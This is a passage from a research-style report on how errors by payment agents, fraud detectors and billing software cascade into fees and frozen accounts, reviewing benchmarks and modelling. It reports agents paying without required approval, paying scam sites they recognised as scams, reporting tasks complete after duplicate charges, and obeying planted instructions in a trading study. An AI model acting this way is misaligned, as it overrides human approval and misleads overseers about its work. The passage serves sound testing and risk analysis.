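Federal pressure against repeated fees has weakened as well. On 10 April 2026 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, withdrew its 2023 guidance on charging several NSF fees for one transaction. The guidance had warned that the practice could violate the ban on unfair or deceptive acts, according to American Banker's *FDIC rescinds 2023 guidance on nonsufficient-fund fees*. Saunders and Sanchez-Adams write that the agency gave no explanation, but Orrick's *FDIC rescinds guidance on NSF fees* (2026) reports that the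 FDIC considered the guidance too broad and thought it had created uncertainty about what banks must disclose. The ban remains, so a bank that charges three times still takes a legal risk. Canada has capped each NSF fee at C$10 since 12 March 2026, which would limit three fees to C$30.

Overdraft fees, which a bank charges when it makes a payment that the account cannot cover, are far more widespread. Bankrate found them on 94% of accounts, at an average of $26.77. If the bank paid the streaming service on the first attempt, it would charge only one fee and the billing software would not try again, but the owner would still pay about $27 to borrow $20.

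US banks collected $1.6 billion in overdraft fees in the third quarter of 2026, the most in four years (Gandel and Gillison, 2026, *US bank overdraft fees jump 9% to four-year high, data shows*). Saunders and Sanchez-Adams estimate that overdraft and NSF fees together exceed $12 billion a year, almost twice the third-quarter total on an annual basis. Their estimate probably covers more institutions, including credit unions. Neither figure separates fees on payments that agents started from fees on other payments.

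Fees can also cause more fees, because each one lowers the balance available for the next payment. Saunders and Sanchez-Adams describe a woman who misjudged her balance in June 2023 and withdrew $100 too much. Within three days she owed $736 in overdraft fees and $288 in NSF fees, including $32 for a failed charge of 41 cents. If every fee was $32, her bank charged her 32 times. Her account comes from an advocacy group and is surely an extreme case, but a fixed fee for each shortfall was enough to produce it.

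Most customers would pay no fee if an agent mistakenly bought a second coat. In a 2017 CFPB report that Saunders and Sanchez-Adams cite, 9% of accounts accounted for 79% of overdraft and NSF fees, and the median balance in that group was under $350. These customers have the least room for an agent's mistake. If they cannot bring the account back above zero, the bank can close it and report them to screening agencies such as ChexSystems, and other banks may then refuse to open an account for them.

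### Benefit debts in Michigan and Australia

The debts in the examples so far grew out of payments and fees. Government software in Michigan and Australia created debts more directly, by classifying benefits people had received as overpayments.

Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and penalise fraud. The newspaper Northern Express reported that Theresa Martin, a Michigan resident, got a bill for almost $9,000 and was later cleared. Claimants in a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, alleged that the state had collected such debts by seizing tax refunds and garnishing wages.

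The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually reviewed the fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
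| All cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

The Associated Press (2017) reported an earlier error rate of 93%, which is still often repeated, from a partial review of 22,427 computer-only cases. The final figure of 85% is better because it covers almost twice as many cases.

In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. They could still owe the overpayment, though not the penalty, so the reversals do not mean that 85% of these people owed nothing. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

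Investigators had let thousands of mistaken findings stand, so the 44% is a reason for caution about human review. It doesn't reliably measure how much the investigators helped, because the cases that reached them may have differed from the rest.

Many of the mistakes came from averaging quarterly wages across weeks. By May 2017 the agency had overturned 6,872 findings in cases with some staff involvement, and 72% of those reversals involved averaged wages, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Suppose someone earns $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. The $6,000 averages to $462 a week over the whole quarter, so the person appears to have hidden earnings in the seven weeks when they earned nothing.

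Australia's welfare agency made the same mistake on a larger scale in a programme known as Robodebt, which began in 2015. The programme took people's annual income from tax records and often spread it evenly over 26 fortnights to decide what benefits they should have received. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, he put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. Australia has no error rate comparable to Michigan's because the government conceded in 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and that objection applied to every debt based on averaging alone.

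Both programmes used fixed calculations, not agents. They also differ from the bank examples because a government can declare that a person owes money and take it from wages or tax refunds, while a bank can usually take only what reaches the account before it has to turn to collectors or a court. People told they owed a benefit debt might also have to find payslips from years earlier to disprove it, whereas the owner of the two coats has a week-old receipt.

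The benefit errors were easier to repair in one respect, because a single agency had made all the findings and kept the records. Michigan could therefore review all 62,784 cases without waiting for complaints. No company has a comparable list of people who paid late fees because of a mistaken freeze. The bank knows which accounts it froze, and the landlord and the lender know whom they charged, but none of them would normally see the whole $145.

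## Mapping the triggers and estimating whether a chain dies out

A bank does not normally see the late fees that follow a mistaken freeze, but it can work out in advance what a freeze is likely to set off. It can do this with a trigger map, a diagram of the automated systems that act on one kind of account, with an arrow from each system to every other system its output can trigger. By adding numbers to the arrows, the bank can also estimate whether a typical error will die out or keep causing new harm.

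### Drawing the map

The first step is to list every automated system that can move or block the customer's money or add to what the customer owes. The list should include other companies' systems, since a landlord's billing software can do as much damage as the bank's own rules. Each entry should record what the system reads, what it does, how fast it acts, whether anyone can undo the action, who owns it and which systems read its output. The table gives example entries for an account like the one that paid for two coats.

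| System (owner) | Reads | Does | Speed | Can anyone undo it? | Who reads the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent (customer) | Shop pages, replies to its orders | Places orders | Seconds | Usually, by a return | Shop, fraud detector |
| Fraud detector and its rules (bank) | Payment details, device, history | Refuses payments, freezes accounts | Seconds | Yes, but missed bills stay unpaid | Direct debit system, agent |
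| Direct debit system (bank) | Balance, restrictions | Pays or returns debits | A day | The company can try again | Billing software |
| Billing software (landlord) | Returned debits | Adds fees, collects again | Days | If the landlord agrees | Direct debit system, agent |
| Dispute app (customer) | Transactions, fees | Files disputes | Minutes | The customer can withdraw a claim | Dispute filter |
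| Dispute filter (bank) | Claims, account history | Rejects claims, freezes accounts | Seconds | If the customer can reach someone | Direct debit system, agent |

The column on undoing an action needs the most care, because a company can reverse an action without reversing its effects. Lifting a freeze takes seconds, but rent blocked by the freeze stays unpaid until someone sends it again. The speeds show where a person has time to step in. A late fee takes days to arrive, so bank staff have a chance to notice the mistake before then. But an agent may respond to a refused card before anyone has read the alert.

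Ownership shows which arrows a company can remove by itself. Reid and colleagues base their three proposed tiers of governance on this distinction. For systems it does not own, a company will have to fill in some boxes from fee schedules, contracts and payments on test accounts. It should mark these entries as guesses so that nobody mistakes them for measurements.

A missing message can also be a trigger. Apple Card customers were harmed because their disputes never reached Goldman Sachs, so the map should also show what each system does when something it expects fails to arrive. People can carry triggers too. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of language-model agents that trade shares, lists six ways in which one agent affects others: shared inputs, shared models, direct messages, a shared environment, shared memory or tools, and people who copy an agent's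 output to where another agent reads it. The map should therefore include a bank employee who copies a fraud flag from one system into another, even if the employee makes no decision about it.

A customer who reads a statement and files a dispute makes a decision, which by the strict definition ends the cascade. The arrow should still stay on the map, with a note that a person makes this decision, because the customer may soon hand the job to a dispute app.

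### Loops and shared signals

The next step after drawing the arrows is to look for loops, which are paths that lead back to a system they have already passed through. Without a loop, a chain cannot have more steps than there are systems on the map. The freeze that cost $145 had no loop, and the chain ended after two payments failed and two companies charged fees.

Suppose instead that the shopping agent can also pay bills, and it responds to the failed rent payment by trying the owner's account at a second bank. It tries several times to make a large payment from an unfamiliar device, so the second bank's fraud detector freezes that account too. More bill payments then fail, which gives the agent more payments to attempt. Every system has worked as designed, but the map now contains a loop from restriction to failed payment and back.

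Marking systems that read the same signal is also useful, because they can all be wrong together. The fraud detector in the earlier example caught 90% of fraud, wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate payments and was right in 15% of its alerts. Its alert multiplies the odds of fraud by 0.9/0.005, or 180. If a second detector of the same quality flagged the payment on separate evidence, the odds would rise by another factor of 180, and the chance of fraud would be about 97%. If the second detector copied the first one's score, the chance would still be 15%. A rule that requires two alerts before a freeze is therefore a strong safeguard only if the detectors use separate evidence.

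### Agents that look like bots

Fraud tools have long treated machine-like behaviour as a sign of an attack, and agents behave like machines. Sheryl Shinn, chief information officer of Hometown Financial Group, told Banker & Tradesman that these tools look at typing rhythm, mouse movements and activity across channels, and block a transaction if it appears to come from a bot.

Chargebacks911, which sells dispute-handling software, has given a similar warning. Its technology chief, Donald Kossmann, argues that fraud and dispute systems were trained on people's irregular behaviour, while agents are consistent and methodical, according to The Paypers. The company expects more false positives as agents buy more. It stands to gain from such warnings, but this one fits Dentsu's Black Friday trial, where the bank flagged some of the agents' purchases.

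Neither Shinn nor Chargebacks911 gives a rate for this arrow, so a bank that wants one has to measure it on its own accounts. The bank should also count what happens after the first refusal, because an agent's further attempts can trigger more flags.

### Bursts of disputes

When a bank suddenly receives hundreds of similar disputes, they may come from hundreds of victims of one theft or from one person inventing claims. Dispute software makes the two harder to tell apart because it can file many honest claims on the same night in nearly the same words. Banks have good reason to screen for false claims, which accounted for 4.5% of fraud dollars in a survey reported in PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026), roughly double their share a year earlier. That figure is a share of the money lost to fraud, so it doesn't show what proportion of disputes are false.

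The clearest sign of automated filing is the rise in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). It received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024 and 19 times as many as in 2019, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). About 88% concerned credit reports. Orrick reports that the CFPB believes language models, AI agents and credit repair organisations, which charge people to remove bad entries from their credit files, helped drive the increase. The agency has not published a count of the complaints written by software.

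Disputes over card payments have grown far more slowly. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019 (Visa, 2026). The Week's *Customers are embracing ‘friendly fraud’ to get free things* cites a Bloomberg figure of 158 million disputes, up 29% since 2021. Allen's *Chargebacks Are Surging Worldwide, and AI May Be Making the Problem Worse* cites the consultancy Datos Insights, which counts more than 260 million chargebacks in 2025, up from 119 million in 2022. The table converts each increase into an annual rate.

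| Source | What it counts | Earlier year | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Complaints to the regulator | 0.35 million (2019) | 6.6 million | 63% |
| Visa | Disputes on its own network | About 79 million (2019) | 106 million | 5% |
| The Week | Transaction disputes | About 122 million (2021) | 158 million | 7% |
| Allen | Chargebacks worldwide | 119 million (2022) | 260 million | 30% |

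The last two rows can't describe the same set of payments. Mastercard says that about 60% of disputes become chargebacks, so there should be fewer chargebacks than disputes. Visa's figure is the most reliable of the three card figures because the company was counting its own cases, and growth of 5% a year can be explained without AI. The Week attributes much of the rise to "friendly fraud", in which customers dispute purchases they really made, often because they are angry at a company. Automated filing is probably widespread in credit-report complaints, but there is no clear sign of it yet in card disputes.

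Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles complaints between customers and financial firms, estimates from a small early sample that AI contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments. The service says AI helps some people present a clear case, but it has also seen professional representatives answer a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages full of errors, which creates extra work that a count of disputes would not measure.

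The response to the American surge shows how a burst of claims can make it harder for honest claimants to get help. In June 2026 the CFPB began to require identity and address checks and told consumers to exhaust the ordinary dispute process first. Berry reports in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* that consumer advocates warned this would keep people with real problems from getting help. In 2025, companies had already returned about 469,800 complaints as suspected fraud, or 8% of those the CFPB sent them. A single credit reporting agency made more than 90% of these returns, so the figure may reflect that agency's procedures more than the people complaining. Returning a complaint does not freeze anyone's account, but a bank that screened disputes the same way and also froze accounts would repeat what Bank of America did in 2020.

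### Putting numbers on the arrows

For each arrow, the estimate needs the average number of actions of one kind that a single action of another kind causes. These averages form a matrix. All the numbers here are illustrative.

| On average, one … | causes restrictions | causes failed payments | causes disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False restriction | 0 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Failed payment | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
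| Dispute | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

A freeze blocks payment of every bill that falls due while it lasts, two in this example. In three of every ten freezes, the owner's software also disputes something. One failed payment in five leads to another restriction, for example because an agent tries other cards, and one in ten leads to a dispute over the resulting fees. A quarter of disputes look false to the bank, which then imposes a restriction. The new restrictions may fall on the owner's other accounts, or on the same account after the bank has released it.

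Multiplying the actions at each step by the matrix gives the average number of actions at the next step. One false restriction causes an average of 2 failed payments and 0.3 disputes, which in turn cause about 0.48 restrictions (2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.25).

| Step | Restrictions | Failed payments | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
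| 4 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Total over all steps | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.1 |

The number of actions rises and falls from one step to the next, so a single step cannot show whether the chain is dying out. The matrix's largest eigenvalue can. This is the factor by which the number of actions changes per step once the early ups and downs have settled. If it is below 1 the average chain dies out, and if it is above 1 the chain grows. For this matrix it is the largest solution of

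λ³ − 0.475λ − 0.05 = 0,

which is about 0.74. In the long run, each step brings about 74% as many actions as the one before.

The totals come from three equations. Let *r*, *p* and *d* be the total restrictions, failed payments and disputes, including the restriction that started the chain. Then

*r* = 1 + 0.2*p* + 0.25*d*,
*p* = 2*r*,
*d* = 0.3*r* + 0.1*p*.

Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives *r* = 1 + 0.525*r*, so *r* = 1/(1 − 0.525), or about 2.1. The 0.525 is the average number of new restrictions that one restriction leads to before any of those cause more. One false restriction therefore leads to about 4.2 failed payments, about twice as many as it causes directly. With a $35 fee on each, the customer would owe $147 instead of $70.

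The matrix is most useful for seeing how a change to one entry affects the total. The next table varies the number of restrictions that a failed payment causes.

| Restrictions per failed payment | Largest eigenvalue | Total restrictions from one false one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 1.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 3.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | No limit |

Removing this link eliminates almost all the extra restrictions. Stopping disputes from causing restrictions would help less, leaving a total of about 1.7. Restrictions in the table also rise faster near the threshold of about 0.44. An increase from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 1.5 restrictions, and one from 0.3 to 0.4 adds almost 10.

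### The same threshold among trading agents

The matrix is a version of the branching process, a standard model of populations in which each member has a random number of offspring. With only one kind of action, the matrix is a single number *R*, the average number of new cases each case causes. If *R* is below 1, the expected size of a chain is 1/(1 − *R*). *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) uses this formula for faulty changes that spread between coding agents.

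Wang and Saxena apply the one-number model to a malicious instruction that passes from agent to agent. They set *R* = *k* × *p*, where *k* is the number of agents that read each message and *p* is the chance that a reader obeys the instruction and passes it on. In published attack tests, the most resistant model they consider, Claude Opus 4.6, followed planted instructions 10.7% of the time. At that rate, with ten readers per message, *R* is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, and one compromised agent has a 14% chance of starting an outbreak that never dies out. With 20 readers, that chance rises to 85%.

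Most chains die out even when *R* is above 1, as the 14% illustrates. The payment example is similar. If the number of actions each event causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for independent events, then raising the link to 0.5 would make about 15% of false restrictions start an endless chain in the model. At the original 0.2, about 63% would cause no further restriction, so staff who look into a handful of cases will mostly find harmless ones, although the average is 2.1.

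The trading study's probabilities do not apply to payments. They come from deliberate attacks, and Wang and Saxena treat them as upper limits because an agent that obeys an instruction may not pass it on. Payment cascades need no attack and can spread through software that is working correctly, such as billing software that adds a late fee. Wang and Saxena recognise this kind of spread too, and point out that isolating compromised agents cannot stop it when there are none. They also count fraud scoring among the controls that protect payments from a misled agent, but many of the errors on a trigger map begin with fraud scoring.

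### Where the numbers come from

A bank can measure some entries from its own records. For example, it might count the payments that failed during 1,000 account restrictions that it later found to be mistaken. Some of those payments would have failed anyway, so the bank should also count failures on 1,000 similar accounts that it did not restrict. If the restricted accounts had 2,300 failed payments and the others had 300, the entry would be (2,300 − 300)/1,000, or 2.

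The choice of cases can bias the result. A bank discovers most of its mistakes when customers complain, so its list omits customers who gave up. Reviewing a random sample of restrictions would find some of these customers. A restriction that follows both a failed payment and a dispute should count under only one of them, or the total will be too high.

Other entries depend on records the bank does not have. It cannot see when another bank freezes the customer's other account, so it will tend to underestimate how often a failed payment leads to a restriction. Public cases rarely supply this information. The CFPB's order against Bank of America, for instance, lacks the totals needed to calculate how many restrictions an average dispute caused.

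Small samples give imprecise estimates. Suppose a bank examines 100 failed payments and finds that they led to 20 restrictions. The estimate is 0.2 restrictions per failed payment, but the true average could plausibly be from 0.12 to 0.31, which puts the total number of restrictions between 1.6 and 3.9. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting a single 2.1, and planning for the upper end is safer. Until better data exist, the matrix is more useful for comparing links than for predicting how many customers will be harmed.

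### Where the estimate goes wrong

The eigenvalue measures growth per step, not per unit of time. At an eigenvalue of 1.06, a chain takes about 12 steps to double. That would be two hours for programs that respond every ten minutes, and 24 weeks if each step waits two weeks for a bill or a bank's decision. People could not meet in time to stop the faster chain, but bank staff could handle the slower one case by case. Long delays also make triggers harder to detect. A bank that follows each dispute for 30 days will miss the reversal of a provisional credit on day 80.

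Overload changes the matrix entries. The calculation assumes that the thousandth dispute has the same effect as the first, but when disputes surged at Bank of America in 2020, the bank replaced its investigations with a filter that froze accounts. A matrix built from the quiet months before the surge would have been badly wrong by October. Each dispute costs a US institution between $9.08 and $10.32 to process, according to figures Allen relays, so 100,000 extra disputes would cost about $1 million and take up the time of staff who could otherwise be correcting mistakes.

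A chain that dies out on average can still grow for some customers. Suppose a failed payment causes 0.5 restrictions for one customer in ten and about 0.17 for the rest. The average is still 0.2 and the eigenvalue still 0.74, but the chain grows for the first group, who are likely to have low balances and several bills due in the same week. Separate matrices for customers with high and low balances would reveal the problem.

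Errors that hit many accounts at once are even harder to model. Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which hundreds of agents traded one stock according to decisions measured in real language models. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, mostly because nearly all of them read it and sold within the same four-minute cycle. When each agent traded on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, the market crashed in only 13% of runs. A branching model that starts from one error would miss this danger, because the headline did not have to spread from agent to agent.

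The payment equivalent would be a faulty update to a fraud model that many banks buy from the same supplier. Using several suppliers may help less than it seems. Wang and Saxena cite a study of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both made a mistake, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

In the same simulation, a safeguard also caused a true chain reaction. Each agent had a stop-loss, a rule that sells its shares once its loss reaches 3%. The first sales lowered the price enough to set off other agents' stop-losses, and in 400 of 450 trials the price fell by more than half. When the rule stopped the agent from trading instead of selling its shares, it no longer added to the fall. A trigger map should therefore include safeguards, with their own arrows.

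The estimate can also be too high, because a customer has a finite number of accounts. A bank cannot freeze an account that is already frozen, so a chain that grows without limit in the model will in practice stop once all the customer's accounts are frozen. *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model* (2026) measured this effect in a simulation of residents who move house when too few of their neighbours resemble them. Well below the threshold, 1/(1 − *R*) matched the average chain length to within about 15%. At higher settings, where chains overlapped, the formula predicted chains about twice as long as those in the simulation. Housing is very different from banking, but overlap should distort the formula in the same direction for any finite number of accounts.

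Agents can create routes for failure that are not on the map, for example by turning to a bank transfer or a loan when a card fails. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* assumes that the chance of passing on a fault is fixed, but acknowledges that this is a simplification because coding agents adapt and can create new routes. A company should redraw its map whenever an agent gains access to another account or payment method, and treat the old numbers as guesses until it measures them again.

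## Testing payment and banking agents before they handle money

A company can measure some of an agent's errors before giving it access to a real account by having it handle simulated money and comparing its actions with the correct ones. Researchers published several such tests in 2026. Most examine one agent at a time, so they show how often an agent makes mistakes that could start a cascade, but not how other companies' software would respond.

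### A fee charged twice

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, xAI's Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. Each model attempted every task eight times. The agents could read account records, contracts and emails, and could also post transactions and send messages. In half the tasks, they also dealt with a simulated bank employee who answered questions, approved payments and changed his instructions. An attempt had to meet every requirement to pass, and 658 of the 1,600 attempts (41%) passed.

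In one task, the bank owed a customer credit for two merchant returns, minus a processing fee on each. In most attempts, the agent deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again as separate transactions.

| | Return A | Return B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit before the fee | $8,806.98 | $6,479.31 | $15,286.29 |
| Fee | $137.80 | $206.40 | $344.20 |
| Correct amount for the customer | $8,669.18 | $6,272.91 | $14,942.09 |
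| Fee charged a second time | $137.80 | $206.40 | $344.20 |
| Amount the customer received | $8,531.38 | $6,066.51 | $14,597.89 |

Grok charged the fees twice in all eight attempts, Gemini and Sol in seven each, and Opus in five. In 23 of these 27 attempts, the customer ended up $344.20 short. In the other four, all by Grok, the agent also overlooked an earlier refund, so the customer received too much overall. Each transaction looks reasonable by itself, so a check that examined them one at a time would probably approve them all.

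Checking only the total can also miss errors. In another task, the agents had to divide $40,000 among three business partners. All 32 attempts paid out exactly $40,000, but 15 gave one partner $165 too much at the expense of the other two.

Some agents also paid without permission. Rupawalla audited nine tasks in which someone had to approve a payment before the agent made it. Of the 255 attempts that made a payment, 41 paid without approval or paid a different amount from the one approved. Grok had no such failures. The simulated bank's software let these payments through, so the approval step worked only if the agent waited for it.

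One successful demonstration is weak evidence that an agent will succeed on the next attempt. Grok tried each of the 25 tasks with the simulated employee eight times. It passed 22 of them at least once, but none all eight times.

The 41% error rate can't be generalized to banking as a whole, because Rupawalla chose the tasks instead of sampling them from a bank's work. Some of the models under test also helped write the tasks, play the employee and grade the results. Rupawalla keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train future models on them, but this also prevents other researchers from repeating the test. The test also does not simulate what follows a mistake, such as a failed rent debit for a customer who is $344.20 short.

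### Paying a seller again

Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave agents running on 12 models small budgets to buy financial data from simulated sellers, some of which were dishonest. The payments were real transfers of USDC, a digital dollar, on the Solana blockchain. Each model attempted each of the 80 payment tasks once, and 175 of the 960 runs failed.

| Main reason for the failure | Runs |
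|---|---|
| The agent paid twice | 55 |
| The agent paid more than the list price | 55 |
| The final answer was wrong | 25 |
| The data was wrong, untraceable or never arrived | 12 |
| The quote had expired or the client had not approved the seller | 10 |
| The expense report was wrong | 10 |
| The agent did not finish | 8 |

When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agent paid in 52 of 108 cases. Results varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Three models each passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors, but GPT-6 Luna passed only 36.

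A failed run did not always cost the client more. In one task, a seller asked for a second payment of $0.001 for a sheet of company figures. Sonnet paid, spent $0.013 in total and failed. Opus refused, bought the sheet elsewhere for $0.010, spent $0.022 in total and passed. The failure count therefore measures unsafe behaviour better than losses, though penalising the duplicate payment makes sense because a seller who succeeds once may ask again.

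An agent with a perfect score on 80 tasks could also plausibly have a true error rate as high as about 3.75%, because the upper limit after *n* independent trials without an error is about 3/*n*. A company that wanted evidence of fewer than one error in 1,000 payments would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. However, 26 of the 80 tasks centered on dishonest sellers, so agents would probably fail less often in ordinary shopping. The researchers work for BlockRun, which runs the service used to connect to the models and has a commercial interest in agents' payments.

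An agent may recognise a fraud and pay anyway. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites and sent agents to them with ordinary errands. The six models tested completed the harmful final step, such as a payment, on 11% to 35% of the sites. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, they recognised 88% to 100% of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the widest gap between recognising scams and avoiding them. It recognised 98% but completed the harmful step on 35%. A company therefore can't learn much about how its agent will act on a scam site by asking it questions about fraud.

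A one-sentence warning made the agents fall for fewer scams but also complete fewer purchases on legitimate sites. The agents could fall for real scam sites more often than these rebuilt ones, because the researchers made sure every rebuilt site contained a visible warning sign and had to add one themselves to about half of the sites.

### What a fraud detector catches

If an agent pays the wrong amount or the wrong seller, a fraud detector may still notice. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) measured how often this happens in simulated purchases, with prices and failure rates drawn from agents' real payments. It tested 20 kinds of fraud, including six in which a genuine seller takes more than it should.

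A detector can catch every fraud by flagging everything, so its catch rate means little without its false-positive rate. Srivastava and Paul set their detector's thresholds using only honest sessions, aiming to flag no more than 10% of them. It flagged 6.5% of new honest sessions.

| What happened in the session | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| The agent gave a false identity | 100% |
| A seller got the agent to retry and pay again | 100% |
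| A payment exceeded the agent's limit | 90% |
| The agent split a payment to stay under its limit | 53% |
| A seller charged 15% to 70% too much | 3% |
| A seller added an invented fee | 0% |
| Nothing was wrong | 6.5% |

The detector did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds of attack. Overcharging is hard to catch because legitimate prices also change between the quote and the payment, and a stricter rule would block about a fifth of legitimate purchases. Allowing more false positives raised the overall share of attacks caught from 26% at a target false positive rate of 1% to 44% at 5% or 10% and 69% at 20%.

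If one session in 1,000 were fraudulent, as in the earlier example of a bank's fraud detector, and this detector caught 44% of the fraud, fewer than one in 100 of the sessions it flagged would be fraudulent. A company could use such flags to decide which agents to watch, but should not freeze accounts because of them.

The detector flagged 410 of 411 sessions in which an agent had accidentally paid twice, but it could not distinguish these accidents from deliberate fraud. A bank that restricted accounts after every duplicate payment would therefore punish customers for their agents' mistakes.

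Having a person review each flag makes financial sense only for larger payments. The median payment in the real data was $0.007, and Srivastava and Paul assume that a review costs $1. They estimate that the detector would start to pay for itself at a median payment of about $0.05, so reviewing a flagged payment for a $200 coat would easily make sense.

The percentages for individual frauds are rough, since each comes from about 30 sessions and could be off by 19 percentage points. The same researchers wrote both the attacks and the detector. Payments in the benchmark are irreversible, so it contains no disputes. The researchers expect that where customers can reverse a payment, the main danger will become false claims that an agent acted without permission, but they didn't test this.

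### When every agent protects itself

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) studies what happens when agents share a financial system, using a framework of three games called FRAIL. In the bank-run game, 15 agents have deposits at one bank for 12 rounds. Each round, every agent gives a probability that it will withdraw, and the software uses that probability to decide at random whether it does. The bank pays withdrawals from its cash first, then by selling long-term assets at a discount. It fails when it can't pay or when it owes more than it owns.

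In the debt game, eight lenders choose whether to extend a loan when it falls due or demand repayment. In the crowdfunding game, a project needs 14 units of money from 15 possible backers. Fu and colleagues ran each game five times with each of seven models, then repeated the runs with three ways for agents to make promises that the software enforced.

| Share of runs that failed | Bank run | Debt | Crowdfunding |
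|---|---|---|---|
| No promises | 77% | 83% | 23% |
| The bank, borrower or founder pays for promises | 46% | 49% | 3% |
| The bank, borrower or founder asks for unpaid promises | 29% | 37% | 14% |
| Participants form their own coalition | 26% | 43% | 14% |

In the bank run game, an agent that joined a coalition couldn't withdraw its deposit until it gave notice and left. Members could see how much the others had committed and could vote to tell outsiders. Coalitions cut failures from 77% to 26%. With them, five models saved the bank every time, and all nine remaining failures came from two of OpenAI's GPT models. Success in one game didn't always carry over to another. Without promises, DeepSeek's agents saved the bank in all five runs but failed in all five runs of the debt game.

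The timing of commitments seems to matter more than payment. When participants had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. Early commitments may not explain the whole difference, because agents inclined to stay would both commit early and keep the bank from failing.

FRAIL is relevant to cascades because each act that protects one party leaves others worse off. When an agent withdraws its owner's deposit to protect it, the bank has to sell assets at a loss, which leaves less money for the other depositors and gives them more reason to withdraw. Protective acts in payment systems can also compound for a single customer. For example, a bank may freeze an account to stop a thief, and the customer's agent may then trigger a second freeze at another bank while trying to pay the rent.

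But FRAIL does not test account freezes. It has no fraud detector, disputes or landlord. Its runs also start without an error, so they do not meet the definition of a cascade. The games are simplified, and Fu and colleagues chose the numbers so that either outcome was possible. The 77% therefore depends on their settings as well as the models, although only three of 20 runs of the bank game succeeded when the researchers made conditions more favourable.

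Every agent in a run also used the same model, which may make the agents act more alike than the agents of a real bank's customers would. With only five runs per model, a model that saved the bank 45% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of failing every run.

### How to test a whole chain

A company can find out what follows an agent's mistake by connecting simulated versions of the systems on its trigger map, introducing one error and tracking its effects. Engineers call this fault injection. Fault injection on running services became known as chaos engineering, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces to the Simian Army, a set of tools Netflix used to deliberately break parts of its own service.

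This kind of test needs a customer with an income, a balance and bills. It also needs a bank with a fraud detector and its rules, a direct debit system and a dispute filter, plus billing software for the landlord and the lender. The customer's shopping agent and dispute app should be the real programs with their real instructions, because a fixed rule would be a poor substitute for an agent's choices. Everything else can run on a simulated clock that skips the days between events. The clock should cover at least 120 days, since a provisional credit can stay in an account for almost 90 days before the bank takes it back.

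The company runs each case from the same starting point, once with the error and once without, and attributes the difference to the error. An agent may behave differently in two identical runs, so the company needs to repeat each pair many times. Testing four errors would cover most of the failure chains described so far.

| Error | How to introduce it | A good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| False alert | The detector flags one legitimate purchase | The bank clears the flag before a bill falls due |
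| Duplicate charge | The shop charges twice for one order | The customer gets one refund and keeps access to the account |
| Lost message | A dispute leaves the app but never reaches the bank | The app or the owner notices the silence and sends it again |
| Late reply | The shop confirms an order after the agent has stopped waiting | The agent does not order again |

Late replies deserve particular attention. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, introduced faults of this sort into 25,930 simulated episodes, in which agents sent emails, charged customers and did other office work. If a service had completed an action but its confirmation got lost, the leading models usually checked the records and repeated the action in only 0.5% of episodes. If the request was still on its way, the records showed nothing yet, and the same models' retries produced a duplicate in 56% of episodes.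 More careful checking could not have solved this, because a slow request and a failed one look identical until the slow one arrives. (An idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeat, can.)

Testers should get the results from the simulated accounts rather than from the agent's report, because in 90% of Li's episodes with a duplicate charge, the agent reported that it had completed the task. Li counts a duplicate charge even if the agent later refunded it. This is the right choice for a chain test because the extra charge can make a bill payment fail before the refund arrives.

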